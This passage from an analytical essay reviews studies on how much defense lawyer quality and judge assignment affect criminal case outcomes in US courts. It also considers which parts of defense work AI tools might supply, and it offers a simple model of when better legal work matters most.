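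In federal courts, the better results seem to have come mainly from bargaining. Salaried public defenders share the cases of defendants who can't afford a lawyer with private "panel" attorneys, whom the government pays by the hour. Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, studied about 45,000 cases from 1997 to 2001, in districts where the split between the two seemed to be random. Around 97% of defendants were found guilty, and having a panel attorney raised that figure by only 0.3 points. But clients of panel attorneys received sentences about 5 months longer, in a sample where the average sentence was about 30 months. (A second calculation in the same paper puts the difference at nearly 8 months.)

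The differences were largest for drug and weapons offenses. In many of these cases, the law set a minimum sentence, so a judge could do little for a defendant after conviction. A lawyer could still persuade the prosecutor to accept a plea to a lesser charge, and panel attorneys were about 8 percentage points less likely to get such a plea. Negotiation with the prosecutor therefore matters more when a rule limits the judge's discretion.

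Panel attorneys also took about 20 days longer to finish a case. For much of the period, they earned more per hour in court than out of it, which gave them little reason to settle early. In three districts where Iyengar could look up individual lawyers, the panel attorneys were less experienced and had attended lower-ranked law schools. Those differences, together with pay and caseload, accounted for more than half of the gap in sentences.

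Compared with other lawyers, public defenders shortened average sentences by about 31% in Philadelphia, 16% in the federal courts and 10% in San Francisco. The effect may be smaller where the other lawyers have better pay and support, but the studies also cover very different crimes, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### One lawyer against another

Lawyers in the same office, or on the same court list, have similar pay and support, so differences between their results should better reflect individual skill and effort.

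In Las Vegas, the public defender's office booked its lawyers for hearing dates months ahead, and the court later filled those dates with whatever felony cases came in. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compared 76 of these lawyers across 11,866 cases. Of the defendants, 39% went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th.

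The 14-point figure is probably too high, because it includes differences due to chance. The lawyers averaged about 156 cases each. If all 76 had been equally good, chance alone would still have given their incarceration rates a standard deviation of about 4 points, and a gap of about 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Abrams and Yoon showed that the lawyers differed by more than chance would explain, but they don't describe removing chance from the 14 points. Because independent sources of variation combine as squares, a rough correction is to subtract the square of the chance gap, which leaves about 10 points (14² − 10² ≈ 10²). That is still a large difference, given that an office calendar determines which lawyer a defendant gets. The article also gives two figures for the gap in sentence length, 1.2 months in the introduction and 5.8 months in the results, so neither is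 safe to use.

Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) deal with luck more carefully in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*. They studied misdemeanor cases from 2013 to 2022 in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. The county worked through an alphabetical list to assign private lawyers to defendants who could not afford one. After removing cases where the assignment might not have been random, the researchers had 20,895 charges and 180 lawyers.

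They measured each lawyer's value-added, a method that economists developed to evaluate teachers. It has three steps:

1. Predict each charge's chance of dismissal from the type of charge, the defendant's background, and the court and month. Then subtract the prediction from what happened. If a charge had a 50% chance of dismissal, the lawyer scores +50 points if it is dismissed and −50 if it is not.
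2. Average the lawyer's scores, leaving out the month under study. Otherwise a lucky result would make the lawyer look good and then seem to confirm that the lawyer was good.
3. Shrink the average toward zero, by more for lawyers with fewer cases, because their averages contain more luck.

The third step multiplies a lawyer's average by the share of the variation in lawyers' averages that comes from real differences between lawyers. Suppose those differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. Over 100 charges, as in a trial group of 100 people, luck has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The multiplier is then 3² ÷ (3² + 5²), or 0.26, so a lawyer who scored 10 points above average would be estimated at 2.6 points above average. With 900 charges, the estimate would be 7.6 points.

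A lawyer whose value-added was one standard deviation higher raised the chance of dismissal by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 53%. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised it by 6 points. The true differences may be somewhat larger, because shrinking the estimates narrows the spread between them.

The effect on jail was smaller. A one-standard-deviation improvement reduced the chance of a jail sentence by 0.7 to 0.8 points, from an average of 33%, and had no clear effect on sentence length. So if 100 defendants swapped an average lawyer for one better than about five lawyers in six, two or three more would have a charge dismissed, and about one more would avoid jail. (Lawyers who were good at getting dismissals were not always the best at avoiding jail. When the researchers measured value-added by jail sentences instead, one standard deviation was worth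 2.5 points.)

These effects are modest, but worth having if they cost little. Even if an AI tool made every lawyer in Travis County one standard deviation better, which would be an extraordinary success by the standards of legal training, most defendants would get the same result as before.

### What makes a lawyer good?

In Travis County, a defense lawyer's résumé predicted little about how good the lawyer was. The better lawyers had slightly less experience and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Race, experience and law school together explained only 8% of the variation in value-added. If legal knowledge were the main difference between good defense lawyers and average ones, experience and law school should have predicted more.

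This doesn't mean that experience makes lawyers worse. The average lawyer on the Travis County list had practiced for 21 years. Lawyers with that much experience, or with a prestigious degree, can often find better-paid work than court-appointed misdemeanors, so those who still take these cases may be unusual. Mikdash and colleagues also think this kind of selection matters.

The other studies differ on whether it matters which law school a lawyer attended. In Las Vegas, ten more years in the office reduced the chance of incarceration by 1.7 percentage points and shortened sentences by about 17%, while law school made no detectable difference. In the three federal districts, experience and law school both seemed to help. Abrams and Yoon point out that hiring can hide the value of a credential, because an office may hire someone from a lower-ranked school only if that person is impressive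 in other ways.

The evidence on what the best lawyers did is more useful, although it comes from a narrower analysis by Mikdash and colleagues of why good lawyers helped Black defendants more. A one-standard-deviation increase in lawyer quality raised the dismissal rate by 4 percentage points for Black defendants and 2 points for White defendants. Having a lawyer from the top 10% raised the rate by 6 to 9 points more for Black defendants than for White defendants.

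Nearly all of that extra benefit came from dismissals before trial. Cases of the top lawyers' Black clients also ended 25 to 36 days sooner, relative to those of White clients. There was no sign that the top lawyers filed more motions for Black clients or took more of their cases to trial, though the estimates are imprecise. These results suggest that the lawyers were persuading prosecutors rather than judges or juries.

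The extra benefit was also concentrated in charges that are hard to prove. These include charges that require proof of intent, such as making a false report, and charges that depend on a subjective judgment, such as disorderly conduct. For these charges, top lawyers raised dismissals by 15 points more for Black defendants than for White ones. For charges that usually rest on clear evidence, such as drug possession or driving with an invalid license, the difference was much smaller and could easily be due to chance. The study tested only the gap between Black and White defendants, so it does not directly show that good lawyers matter more in ambiguous cases whatever the defendant's race. That would make sense, though, since a prosecutor has more reason to hesitate in such cases.

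The reason for the gap is less clear. Differences in the types of charges that Black and White defendants faced don't seem to explain it, since most of the gap remained after adjusting for them. The police may have brought weaker cases against Black defendants, which would leave more marginal cases for a good lawyer to win. Courts dismissed a slightly larger share of charges against Black defendants (56%) than against White defendants (51%), which fits this explanation but is far from proof of it.

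Lawyers who did especially well for Black clients were no better than average for White clients, and vice versa. Perhaps representing the two groups takes different skills, but luck may explain part of the pattern. The average lawyer handled only about 38 charges against Black defendants, a small sample for measuring skill.

### Social workers, bail hearings and early visits

Three other studies looked at help that goes beyond arguing the case or that begins sooner than usual. The largest, *The Effects of Holistic Defense on Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Anderson, Buenaventura and Heaton, 2019), compared two public defense organizations in the Bronx, New York. The Bronx Defenders put criminal lawyers in teams with social workers, investigators, and lawyers who handle housing, immigration and family problems. The Legal Aid Society took a more traditional approach. Which organization represented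 a defendant depended largely on which one was covering the court shift when the defendant first appeared.

Across more than half a million cases, the team approach had no effect on convictions, but it reduced the chance of a jail or prison sentence by 16% and the expected length of a sentence by 24%. As in Philadelphia, the help affected sentences much more than convictions. A likely reason is that the teams could offer a prosecutor or judge an alternative to jail, such as a place in a treatment program. A well-written sentencing memorandum can describe that program, but somebody has to find the place and get the client to accept it.

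*The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings* (Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, 2023) reports a field experiment in Pittsburgh that put a public defender in the first bail hearing, where defendants had previously had no lawyer. The defenders helped mainly by being present and arguing for release in hearings that were usually short. Judges required money bail less often, and fewer defendants stayed in jail. Defendants were no more likely to miss their next hearing, although new arrests for theft rose in the short term. Because the experiment compared having a lawyer with having none, it provides little evidence about the value of a better lawyer. It suggests that even brief help can matter if it reaches the judge before the decision.

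In a pilot program in Santa Clara County, California, public defenders began work even earlier. They met some people in jail before their first court appearance, instead of waiting for the court to appoint a lawyer. *The Effect of Pre-Arraignment Legal Representation on Criminal Case Outcomes* (Lacoe, Fischer and Raphael, 2023) reports large gains in pretrial release and dismissals. But the pilot did not choose its clients by lottery, so they may have differed from other defendants in ways that affected the results. This makes the size of the gains much less certain than in Pittsburgh or the Bronx.

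### Which parts could AI supply?

None of these studies separates the effect of better analysis from the effect of a lawyer's time, presence or reputation. Still, they describe the lawyers' work in enough detail to identify which parts AI could plausibly do.

AI could most clearly help defense lawyers with reading and analysis. Anderson and Heaton looked at forty Philadelphia death penalty cases in which courts later found that an appointed lawyer had failed the client, and saw a pattern of poor preparation. In one case, the lawyer had never met the defendant before trial and remembered only one phone call, which lasted less than half an hour. AI could have read the case file, built a timeline, listed contradictions between witnesses and drafted questions for them. It could do the same for a misdemeanor lawyer with too many clients, who might otherwise miss that the police report contains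 no evidence of intent.

AI could also provide a second opinion. One appointed lawyer in Philadelphia described "defense lawyer syndrome", in which lawyers who work alone overestimate the strength of their case and advise clients to reject plea offers they should accept. The public defenders had a partner to argue with. An AI tool could set out the prosecution's best case and estimate the chances at trial, but it would have to do so even when the lawyer would not welcome the results.

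AI can do only part of an investigation. For Ana, the invented defendant accused of stealing $70 of cosmetics, AI could point out that the shop's cameras may have recorded the checkout, write the request for the footage and search through hours of it. But a person may have to go to the shop before the recording disappears, or find the cashier and persuade her to talk. For mitigation, AI can request school and medical records and turn them into a clear life history, but a client may reveal childhood abuse only to someone he has learned to trust.

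Speed could be one of AI's biggest advantages. A San Francisco public defender has an hour to read the papers for several defendants and speak to all of them. AI could summarize the papers in minutes, leaving most of the hour for the conversations. But faster reading doesn't help a person in a cell without a phone or a lawyer. In Pittsburgh, the county had to put defense lawyers in the room.

AI's effect on trust is harder to predict. The Philadelphia public defenders' results seem to have depended on clients accepting advice they did not want to hear. AI can explain a plea offer in the client's own language, as many times as the client likes. None of these studies tested whether a frightened defendant would act on that explanation, or would do so only if it came from a lawyer they already knew.

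Relationships with prosecutors may matter even more, because so many cases end in negotiation. The Travis County results fit two explanations. The first is that the best lawyers notice weaknesses in a case that others miss, and prosecutors drop the charge once someone points them out. AI could help an average lawyer find those weaknesses. The second is that every lawyer sees the weaknesses, but prosecutors listen to the lawyers whose judgment they respect or who they believe would go to trial. AI would add little in that case, and a prosecutor who receives polished letters from every defense lawyer may pay less attention to each of them. The effect is concentrated in hard-to-prove charges, which slightly favors the first explanation because finding a gap in the evidence is an analytical task. However, prosecutors also have the most reason to care which lawyer is asking when a charge is hard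 to prove.

AI also doesn't change what lawyers are paid to do. A Philadelphia lawyer on a flat fee could have used it to prepare each case properly, or to prepare each case as badly as before in half the time and take on twice as many.

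## How much does the sentence depend on which judge hears the case?

Most federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can compare judges much as they compare defense lawyers. If two judges in one courthouse each draw several hundred cases from the same pool, a lasting gap between their average sentences reflects a difference between the judges. A judge's severity is how harsh their sentences are, on average, compared with those of colleagues who draw from the same pool.

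Some courts take great care to assign judges to cases fairly. For *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999), the researchers interviewed court clerks, some of whom drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes after shuffling it in the dark. Other offices didn't use a lottery consistently. The researchers excluded 23 offices, mostly because the judges there had suspiciously different shares of drug, violent and fraud cases.

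An older method was used in a 1974 study, in which 50 federal judges from New York and nearby states read identical reports on a set of defendants and proposed sentences by mail. For one defendant, the proposals ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Anderson and colleagues give several reasons to distrust such numbers: the judges never saw the defendant, they may have made different assumptions about parole, and no lawyer argued for either side. The absence of lawyers matters most here, because it means the study can't show whether a good argument would have brought the judges closer together.

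### Before and after the guidelines

Until the late 1980s, federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. The federal guidelines, which cover crimes committed after November 1, 1987, introduced a grid of 258 boxes, one for each combination of offense level and criminal record. Each box gives a sentencing range, with the top about 25% above the bottom. At first, judges could go outside the range only if the case was unusual or the prosecutor requested it.

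Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared sentences from 1984–85 with sentences from 1994–95. Part of their analysis followed the same 42 judges in nine offices. The judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the total variation in sentences in the earlier period and 1.24% in the later one.

Those small shares understate how much the judge matters to a defendant. Suppose individual sentences have a standard deviation of 50 months, and judges' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 months. Judges then account for only 1% of the variation (5² ÷ 50²), because crimes differ much more than judges do. Yet a defendant would expect a sentence ten months longer from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average than from a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average.

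Comparing averages also misses some of the differences between judges. Suppose one judge gives drug dealers 60 months and fraudsters 20, while another gives both 40. If they hear equal numbers of each, both average 40 months and appear equally severe, even though every defendant would have received a different sentence from the other judge. Hofer and colleagues therefore call the gap in averages the "tip of the iceberg".

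Anderson and colleagues used 77,201 cases from 1981 to 1993, in 26 offices, to estimate the typical gap between the average sentences of two judges in the same office. They counted a dismissal or acquittal as a sentence of zero. The gap fell from 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. In months, it fell only from 4.9 to 3.9, because the average sentence rose from 29 months to about 35.

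The guidelines may explain only part of the drop in differences between judges. In 1986, Congress also set high mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which limited judges in the same years. Before the guidelines, parole officials used their own grid to decide when most prisoners were released, so the time prisoners served may have differed less than the sentences judges announced.

### After the guidelines became advisory

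The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* in January 2005. In December 2007, in *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, it required appeals courts to defer to sentencing judges and allowed departures from the guidelines based solely on a judge's disagreement with them. If discretion causes judges to diverge, the gaps between their sentences should have grown after each date.

The first evidence came from Boston, where the legal scholar Ryan Scott studied 2,262 cases that ten judges decided between 2001 and 2008. In cases without a mandatory minimum, he found that the harsh judges' sentences averaged more than two years longer than the lenient judges' after the rulings. Some judges went below the guideline range in about 16% of cases, as they had before 2005, while others now did so in as many as 53%. In *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines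 Regime*, Yang (2013) is skeptical of the two-year figure. Boston's judges diverged more than those in the average courthouse, and for the period after *Gall*, Scott could not statistically rule out chance as the explanation for the differences between judges in sentence length.

Yang's own study was national. She matched sentencing records to judges and kept only courthouses where defendants' age, sex, race, education and number of dependents did not vary suspiciously from judge to judge. This left 270,334 cases from 2000 to 2009. She then estimated how many months a defendant gains by drawing a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average. The answer was 2.6 months in 2000–03 and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. (Yang's published version (2014) covers almost 400,000 defendants, so its figures may differ slightly from those in the 2013 draft.)

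The timing only partly fits Yang's main finding that the gap between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory. The effect had already risen to 4.0 months between May 2003 and January 2005, when judges had less freedom than before because Congress had limited their reasons for going below the range and told appeals courts to review such decisions strictly. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the effect rose from 1.6 months to 3.2 in that stricter period, fell to 2.4 after *Booker*, and ended at 3.3, so it was almost as large before judges gained discretion as it was at the end.

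Her results on how often judges sentence below the range fit the theory much better. Excluding reductions that prosecutors requested to reward cooperation, a judge one standard deviation more lenient was 4.3 percentage points more likely than average to go below the range in 2000–03. The figure fell to 3.2 points when Congress tightened the rules, rose to 5.9 after *Booker*, and reached 7.4 after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. Judges do seem to diverge when the law allows it, but the effect on sentence length is less certain than the headline result suggests.

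The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers 143,589 cases and 413 judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. It compares each sentence with the bottom of the guideline range instead of using average sentences. For example, a 39-month sentence is 38% below the bottom of a range that starts at 63 months. With this method, it matters less if one judge happened to draw more drug cases than another, because the guidelines already account for the type of crime.

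The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that the standard deviation between judges, averaged across the cities, grew from 5.8 percentage points in 2005–07 to 7.7 in 2007–11 and 8.3 in 2011–17. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judge grew from 18.2 points to 27.6. If these percentages apply to the national average starting point of 60 months, a standard deviation of 8.3 points is about 5 months and a gap of 27.6 points is about 17 months.

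For the three studies whose results can be expressed in months, the table gives the standard deviation of judges' average sentences. Dividing Anderson and colleagues' typical gap between two judges by 1.13 converts it to a standard deviation, assuming judges' averages follow a bell curve.

| Period | Guidelines | Study | Effect of a judge one standard deviation harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | None | Anderson and colleagues | 4.3 months |
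| 1988–93 | Mandatory, phasing in | Anderson and colleagues | 3.5 months |
| 2000–03 | Mandatory | Yang | 2.6 months |
| 2003–05 | Mandatory, strict appeals | Yang | 4.0 months |
| 2005–07 | Advisory | Yang | 4.7 months |
| 2007–09 | Advisory, deferential appeals | Yang | 5.3 months |
| 2005–07 | Advisory | U.S. Sentencing Commission | 3.5 months |
| 2007–11 | Advisory, deferential appeals | U.S. Sentencing Commission | 4.6 months |
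| 2011–17 | Advisory, deferential appeals | U.S. Sentencing Commission | 5.0 months |

The studies are risky to compare because they cover different cases. Yang's figures in the table cover only people sent to prison, while Anderson and colleagues included cases that ended without a conviction. The commission left out about half of all cases, including those where a mandatory minimum equaled or exceeded the bottom of the range. Still, their estimates of the judge's effect all fall between 2.5 and 5.5 months. That matters to a defendant, but it is much smaller than the 17 years between the judges in the mail survey.

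With more freedom, judges became more lenient on average in both Oklahoma City and Chicago, but the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge narrowed in Oklahoma City and widened in Chicago. In Oklahoma City, the average sentence went from 1% below the guideline minimum to 19% below, while the gap shrank from 32 points to 7. In Chicago, the average went from 10% below to 28% below, and the gap grew from 32 points to 50.

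Judges also differ in which defendants they treat more harshly. *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2018) covers more than 500,000 defendants and about 1,400 judges from 1999 to 2015. Black defendants received longer sentences than similar defendants of other races, and the gap was 3.0 months wider under Republican-appointed judges than under Democratic-appointed judges in the same court. Women received shorter sentences than similar men, and that gap was 2.0 months wider under Republican appointees. Neither prosecutors' decisions nor the judges' own race, sex or experience as prosecutors fully explained these patterns.

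In the first years after *Booker*, the difference between Republican and Democratic appointees in the racial sentencing gap grew to 4.7 months. It grew because Democratic appointees used their new freedom to reduce the racial gap in their own sentences, not because Republican appointees became harsher toward Black defendants.

### Why the widest gaps exaggerate

News coverage tends to focus on the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges. In September 2021, the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research center at Syracuse University, published such a comparison, *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*. It covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. TRAC calculated each judge's median prison sentence (half of the judge's defendants received more and half less).

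In half of the courthouses, the judges' highest and lowest median sentences were at least 16 months apart. In seven courthouses all the judges had the same median, but in five the gap was over 60 months. Philadelphia had the widest gap among the big cities, with the medians of its 23 judges ranging from zero to 64 months.

A gap of this kind would appear even if all judges gave the same sentence in the same case. Suppose a courthouse has seven such judges. Each hears 50 cases, the fewest that TRAC accepted, and individual sentences have a standard deviation of 50 months. (In the data that Anderson and colleagues used, it was 50 to 67 months.) Some judges will happen to draw more of the serious cases, so their average sentences will vary with a standard deviation of about 7 months (50 ÷ √50). The highest and lowest of seven such averages are typically 2.7 standard deviations apart, so chance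 alone would produce a gap of about 19 months.

The gap from chance grows with the number of judges and shrinks as each hears more cases:

| Identical judges | 50 cases each | 200 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 7 | 19 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 23 | 27 months | 14 months | 7 months |

TRAC used medians, which a few very long sentences barely affect but which still vary by chance. How much of its 16-month gap is due to chance depends on how many cases each judge had. The average judge in the study sentenced about 345 people. With that many cases each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 months among seven judges. So much of the gap in a typical courthouse is probably real, though it might not be where judges had only 50 or 100 cases each. Chance is also a poor explanation for the gap in Philadelphia, unless its judges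 had very few cases.

Unusual caseloads may also explain the extreme medians. A median of zero means that at least half of a judge's defendants received no prison time, which could be because the judge is remarkably lenient or because of the cases the judge heard. Yang points out that semi-retired judges can often choose which types of cases they take, and some courts send certain cases to particular judges. Her sample lost about half of all cases, largely because she dropped courthouses that failed her test for random assignment. TRAC did not screen courthouses for random assignment, though it warns readers to compare the judges' caseloads before drawing conclusions.

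Anderson and colleagues measured how much chance can distort such comparisons. In 1986–87, the raw average sentences of two judges in the same office typically differed by 31%. When the researchers randomly assigned the same office's cases to identical imaginary judges, the averages still differed by 24%. Their 17% estimate comes from a model that allows for chance. The correction used earlier for the Las Vegas defense lawyers, which subtracts squares, gives a similar 19%.

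The Sentencing Commission did not correct its figures in this way, but chance is unlikely to explain why they rose. Its last period was the longest, so judges in many cities had more cases and chance should have affected their averages less. In Chicago, cases per judge rose from about 75 to 123 while the gap widened. In Oklahoma City, they rose from about 62 to 228, so a smaller effect of chance may partly explain the judges' apparent convergence.

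Even without chance variation, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges overstates how much judges typically differ. If judges' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 months, two randomly chosen judges will typically differ by less than 6 months, but the harshest and most lenient of 23 will differ by about 19 months. A defendant is unlikely to be assigned either of those two judges.

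### The case for discretion

Many lawyers and judges think a gap of a few months between judges is acceptable if it allows sentences to fit the person. A sentencing grid can't anticipate everything that matters. Hofer and colleagues give the example of a defendant who is responsible for young children. Many people would want a judge to consider that, but others would think it unfair to a childless person who had committed the same crime. A rule that forbids judges to consider it makes sentences more uniform only by ignoring a difference between the defendants.

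This argument shows that a smaller gap between judges is not always an improvement. A law that gave everyone ten years, regardless of the facts, would eliminate judge effects completely. But the argument does not justify the gaps, which exist because judges disagree. If judges responded only to the facts of each case and agreed about which facts mattered, their average sentences over similar caseloads would be almost the same.

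It also matters which judges depart from the guidelines. Law360 reported an argument that the guidelines are too severe and that most of the disparity comes from judges who try to be more lenient. The figures from Chicago and the smaller racial gap among Democratic appointees are consistent with this. Anyone who thinks the guidelines are about right will see the same figures as evidence that the disparity is a problem. Federal judges prefer to have the discretion. Yang cites a 2010 survey in which 75% said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, while 3% preferred the mandatory one.

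The strongest practical objection to rigid rules is that they move discretion to prosecutors and the police rather than removing it. If the sentence follows almost automatically from the charge, the prosecutor who chooses the charge largely chooses the sentence. Anderson and colleagues add that an undercover agent can influence the sentence by deciding how much of a drug to buy. Prosecutors also decided who could earn a reduction for helping them, and their policies varied widely. In 1994, 8.5% of defendants in Connecticut received such a reduction, compared with 49.3% in the federal district that includes Philadelphia.

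Yang's results support this objection. When she leaves out cases with mandatory minimums, the effect of a harsher judge falls by roughly 40%. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between judges comes from prosecutors' uneven use of mandatory minimums. The commission notes that some prosecutors may add a charge with a mandatory minimum after learning that the case has gone to a judge they consider too lenient.

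Prosecutors may affect sentences even more than judges do. A study of three federal districts by the criminologist Cassia Spohn and her co-authors found that sentences could vary by as much as 6.5 months between judges and by a year between prosecutors, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Some of the variation between prosecutors could arise because offices may give their most serious cases to particular prosecutors. But a large role for prosecutors fits the evidence that federal public defenders did better mainly through plea bargains.

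### Can a lawyer change the judge's mind?

Differences between judges show that the same facts can lawfully lead to different sentences, and wide gaps between the officials who decide asylum and disability claims suggest the same about those cases. Better legal work can matter at sentencing only if more than one sentence is possible, but that alone is not enough, because a judge's severity does not measure how persuadable the judge is.

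The gap between judges' average sentences does not show how much the quality of legal work matters. In one hypothetical courthouse, one judge always gives 60 months for a certain crime and the other always gives 40, whatever the lawyers say. The gap is 20 months, but a better sentencing memorandum would change neither sentence. In a second courthouse, both judges average 50 months, but each gives 40 when the defense presents the case well and 60 when it does not. A study of judge severity would find no gap there, even though the quality of the legal work changes the sentence by 20 months. These studies also did not test whether harsh judges are harder to persuade than lenient ones.

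In the years after *Gall*, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher added about 5 months to the sentence. In the federal study of defense lawyers, having a panel attorney instead of a public defender added about the same amount. So the type of lawyer can matter about as much as being assigned a fairly harsh judge, although the two estimates come from different years and samples.

A lawyer can also use a judge's record to weigh a plea offer, which doesn't require persuading the judge. TRAC sells reports on individual judges, and an AI tool could summarize a judge's past sentences for similar crimes in seconds. If a prosecutor offers 48 months and the judge usually gives about 36 in such cases, the client may do better to plead guilty without a deal on the sentence. But a lawyer who relied on 50 past cases could easily mistake a low average that arose by chance for leniency.

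## Does wide discretion make legal help matter more or less?

One argument is that wide discretion makes legal help matter more, because it gives lawyers more opportunity to influence the decision. Suppose a benefits office must reject any appeal that arrives after 30 days. Even an excellent letter will fail on day 31. If the office may accept a late appeal for a good reason, a letter with the claimant's hospital discharge papers attached could decide the case. Officials with discretion also need information to make their choice, and someone has to provide it in a form they can use.

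The opposite argument is that discretion makes legal help matter less, because an official who may accept late appeals may also refuse them all. People tend to find an argument more convincing when they already like its conclusion (motivated reasoning). Ryo and Peacock (2021), in *Represented but unequal*, a study of US immigration courts, suggest that judges unsympathetic to immigrants may therefore discount what the immigrants' lawyers say. Strict rules can protect people from such a judge. If the law requires a judge to dismiss an eviction case whenever the landlord's notice is defective, a lawyer who spots the defect can win even before a judge who dislikes tenants, because an appeals court could reverse a refusal. The lawyer has much less leverage if the judge can choose whether to dismiss the case.

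Discretion probably has both effects, so the real question is how they combine. A small model helps with that.

### A model of close and hopeless cases

In a simple model, each case has a score, x, which is the sum of the strength of the case, the leniency of the judge and the quality of the legal work. Luck also affects the outcome, since a witness may do badly or the judge may be in a hurry. Luck is assumed to follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a person wins whenever x plus luck is above zero. The chance of winning is then Φ(x), the share of the curve lying below x.

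Suppose better legal work adds 0.1 to x. The table shows how much this helps, depending on where the case started.

| x before | Chance of winning before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.6 points |
| −1 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 2.5 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0 points |
| +1 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 2.3 points |
| +2 | 97.7% | 98.2% | 0.5 points |

The same improvement in legal work raises the chance of a good outcome about seven times as much in an evenly balanced case as in a nearly hopeless one. Ana, the invented shoplifting defendant, is near +2 if her prosecutor drops almost every first offense and near −2 if the prosecutor drops almost none. Her lawyer's letter helps most when the prosecutor is unsure. The Travis County results fit this pattern, since the best lawyers' extra benefit for Black defendants came mostly in cases with charges that are hard to prove.

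Now suppose either of two judges could hear the same case, which scores −1 with the first and +1 with the second. Their chances of ruling for the person differ by 68 percentage points. Better legal work has a much smaller effect, adding 2.5 points with the harsh judge and 2.3 with the lenient one. Lawyers can therefore affect outcomes even when judges differ widely, so the gaps in federal sentencing don't show that defense lawyers make no difference.

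The model can also represent both arguments about discretion. In a court where every judge puts a typical case at 0, better work gains 4.0 points. If looser rules let half of the judges drift to −1 and half to +1, people still win 50% of the time overall, but the average gain falls to 2.4 points. If the judges drift to −2 and +2, the gain falls to about 0.5. These results illustrate the second argument, that judges who follow their own inclinations leave fewer close cases.

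If the first argument is right, looser rules also make judges pay more attention to what lawyers say. If better work then adds 0.2 to x instead of 0.1, the average gain with judges at −1 and +1 is 4.8 points, more than under the strict rules. In this example, discretion makes legal help more valuable only if it increases the weight of good work by at least two thirds.

Disagreement among judges makes legal help less valuable when cases are evenly balanced, but more valuable when the law or the judges strongly disfavor one side. Consider a court where most people lose. If every judge puts a typical case at −2, better work gains 0.6 points. If half of them move to −3 and half to −1, the average gain rises to about 1.3 points, even though every judge gives the work the same weight as before. Almost nobody wins before the harsh judges either way, but the lenient judges now see cases that are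 close enough for better work to affect the result.

All of this assumes that each judge gives some weight to better work. For a judge who ignores its quality, the 0.1 should be zero. We need evidence to know how common such judges are, and the most useful studies show the effects of both lawyers and decision-makers.

### Two juvenile courts

American juvenile courts once had extremely wide discretion. They were supposed to help children rather than punish them, so hearings were informal and often had no lawyers. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled in *In re Gault* that a child who could be locked up has a right to a lawyer. Gerald Gault was accused of making an indecent phone call, for which Arizona could have held him for up to six years. Clarke and Koch (1980) point out in *Juvenile Court* that the Supreme Court cited no evidence that lawyers would make juvenile hearings fairer or more accurate.

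For *In Defense of Youth*, Stapleton and Teitelbaum (1972) ran the same experiment in two cities, which they called Zenith and Gotham. They randomly chose which children would be offered one of the project's lawyers. The offer came after the authorities had filed a case against the child but before the first court date.

In Zenith, 40% of the children offered a lawyer were found delinquent (the juvenile equivalent of guilty), compared with 56% of those not offered one. In Gotham, the offer had no discernible effect, according to Greiner and Pattanayak, who consider the study one of the few trustworthy ones on legal representation. On the model's scale, the offer in Zenith had an effect of about 0.4, four times the improvement in the table.

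Stapleton and Teitelbaum concluded that a lawyer's effectiveness depends largely on how the hearing is structured and on whether the court's staff and procedures can adapt to someone who contests the case. That supports a version of the second argument. On this account, a hearing in which no objection or cross-examination would change anything hinders the lawyer more than the judge's personal leniency does.

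Random assignment makes the result within each city reliable, but it doesn't show why the results differ between cities. Zenith and Gotham had different judges and children as well as different kinds of hearing, and the kind of hearing was not randomly assigned. The Gotham result may also be too imprecise to rule out an effect like Zenith's.

Clarke and Koch's study of juvenile cases from 1975 and 1976 in Charlotte and Winston-Salem, North Carolina, suggests that neither the lawyer nor the judge mattered much there. The child's record and the seriousness of the offense were the main factors associated with the outcome. Some judges sent more children to state training schools than others, but differences in their cases explained most of this. Whether a child had a private lawyer, an individually appointed one or a specialist juvenile defender made no difference to whether the court found the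 child delinquent or sent the child away.

Clarke and Koch suspected that the lawyers were largely a formality and that people in the court saw them as superfluous. Their evidence is much weaker than the experiment's because lawyers were not randomly assigned to children. Still, the small differences between judges are a reminder that a court can be hard for lawyers to influence even when its judges agree, because everyone in it reacts to the same two or three facts.

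### Asylum and deportation

Immigration courts have some of the widest known gaps in outcomes between decision-makers. To receive asylum, applicants must convince an official that they face persecution for reasons such as their religion or political opinion.

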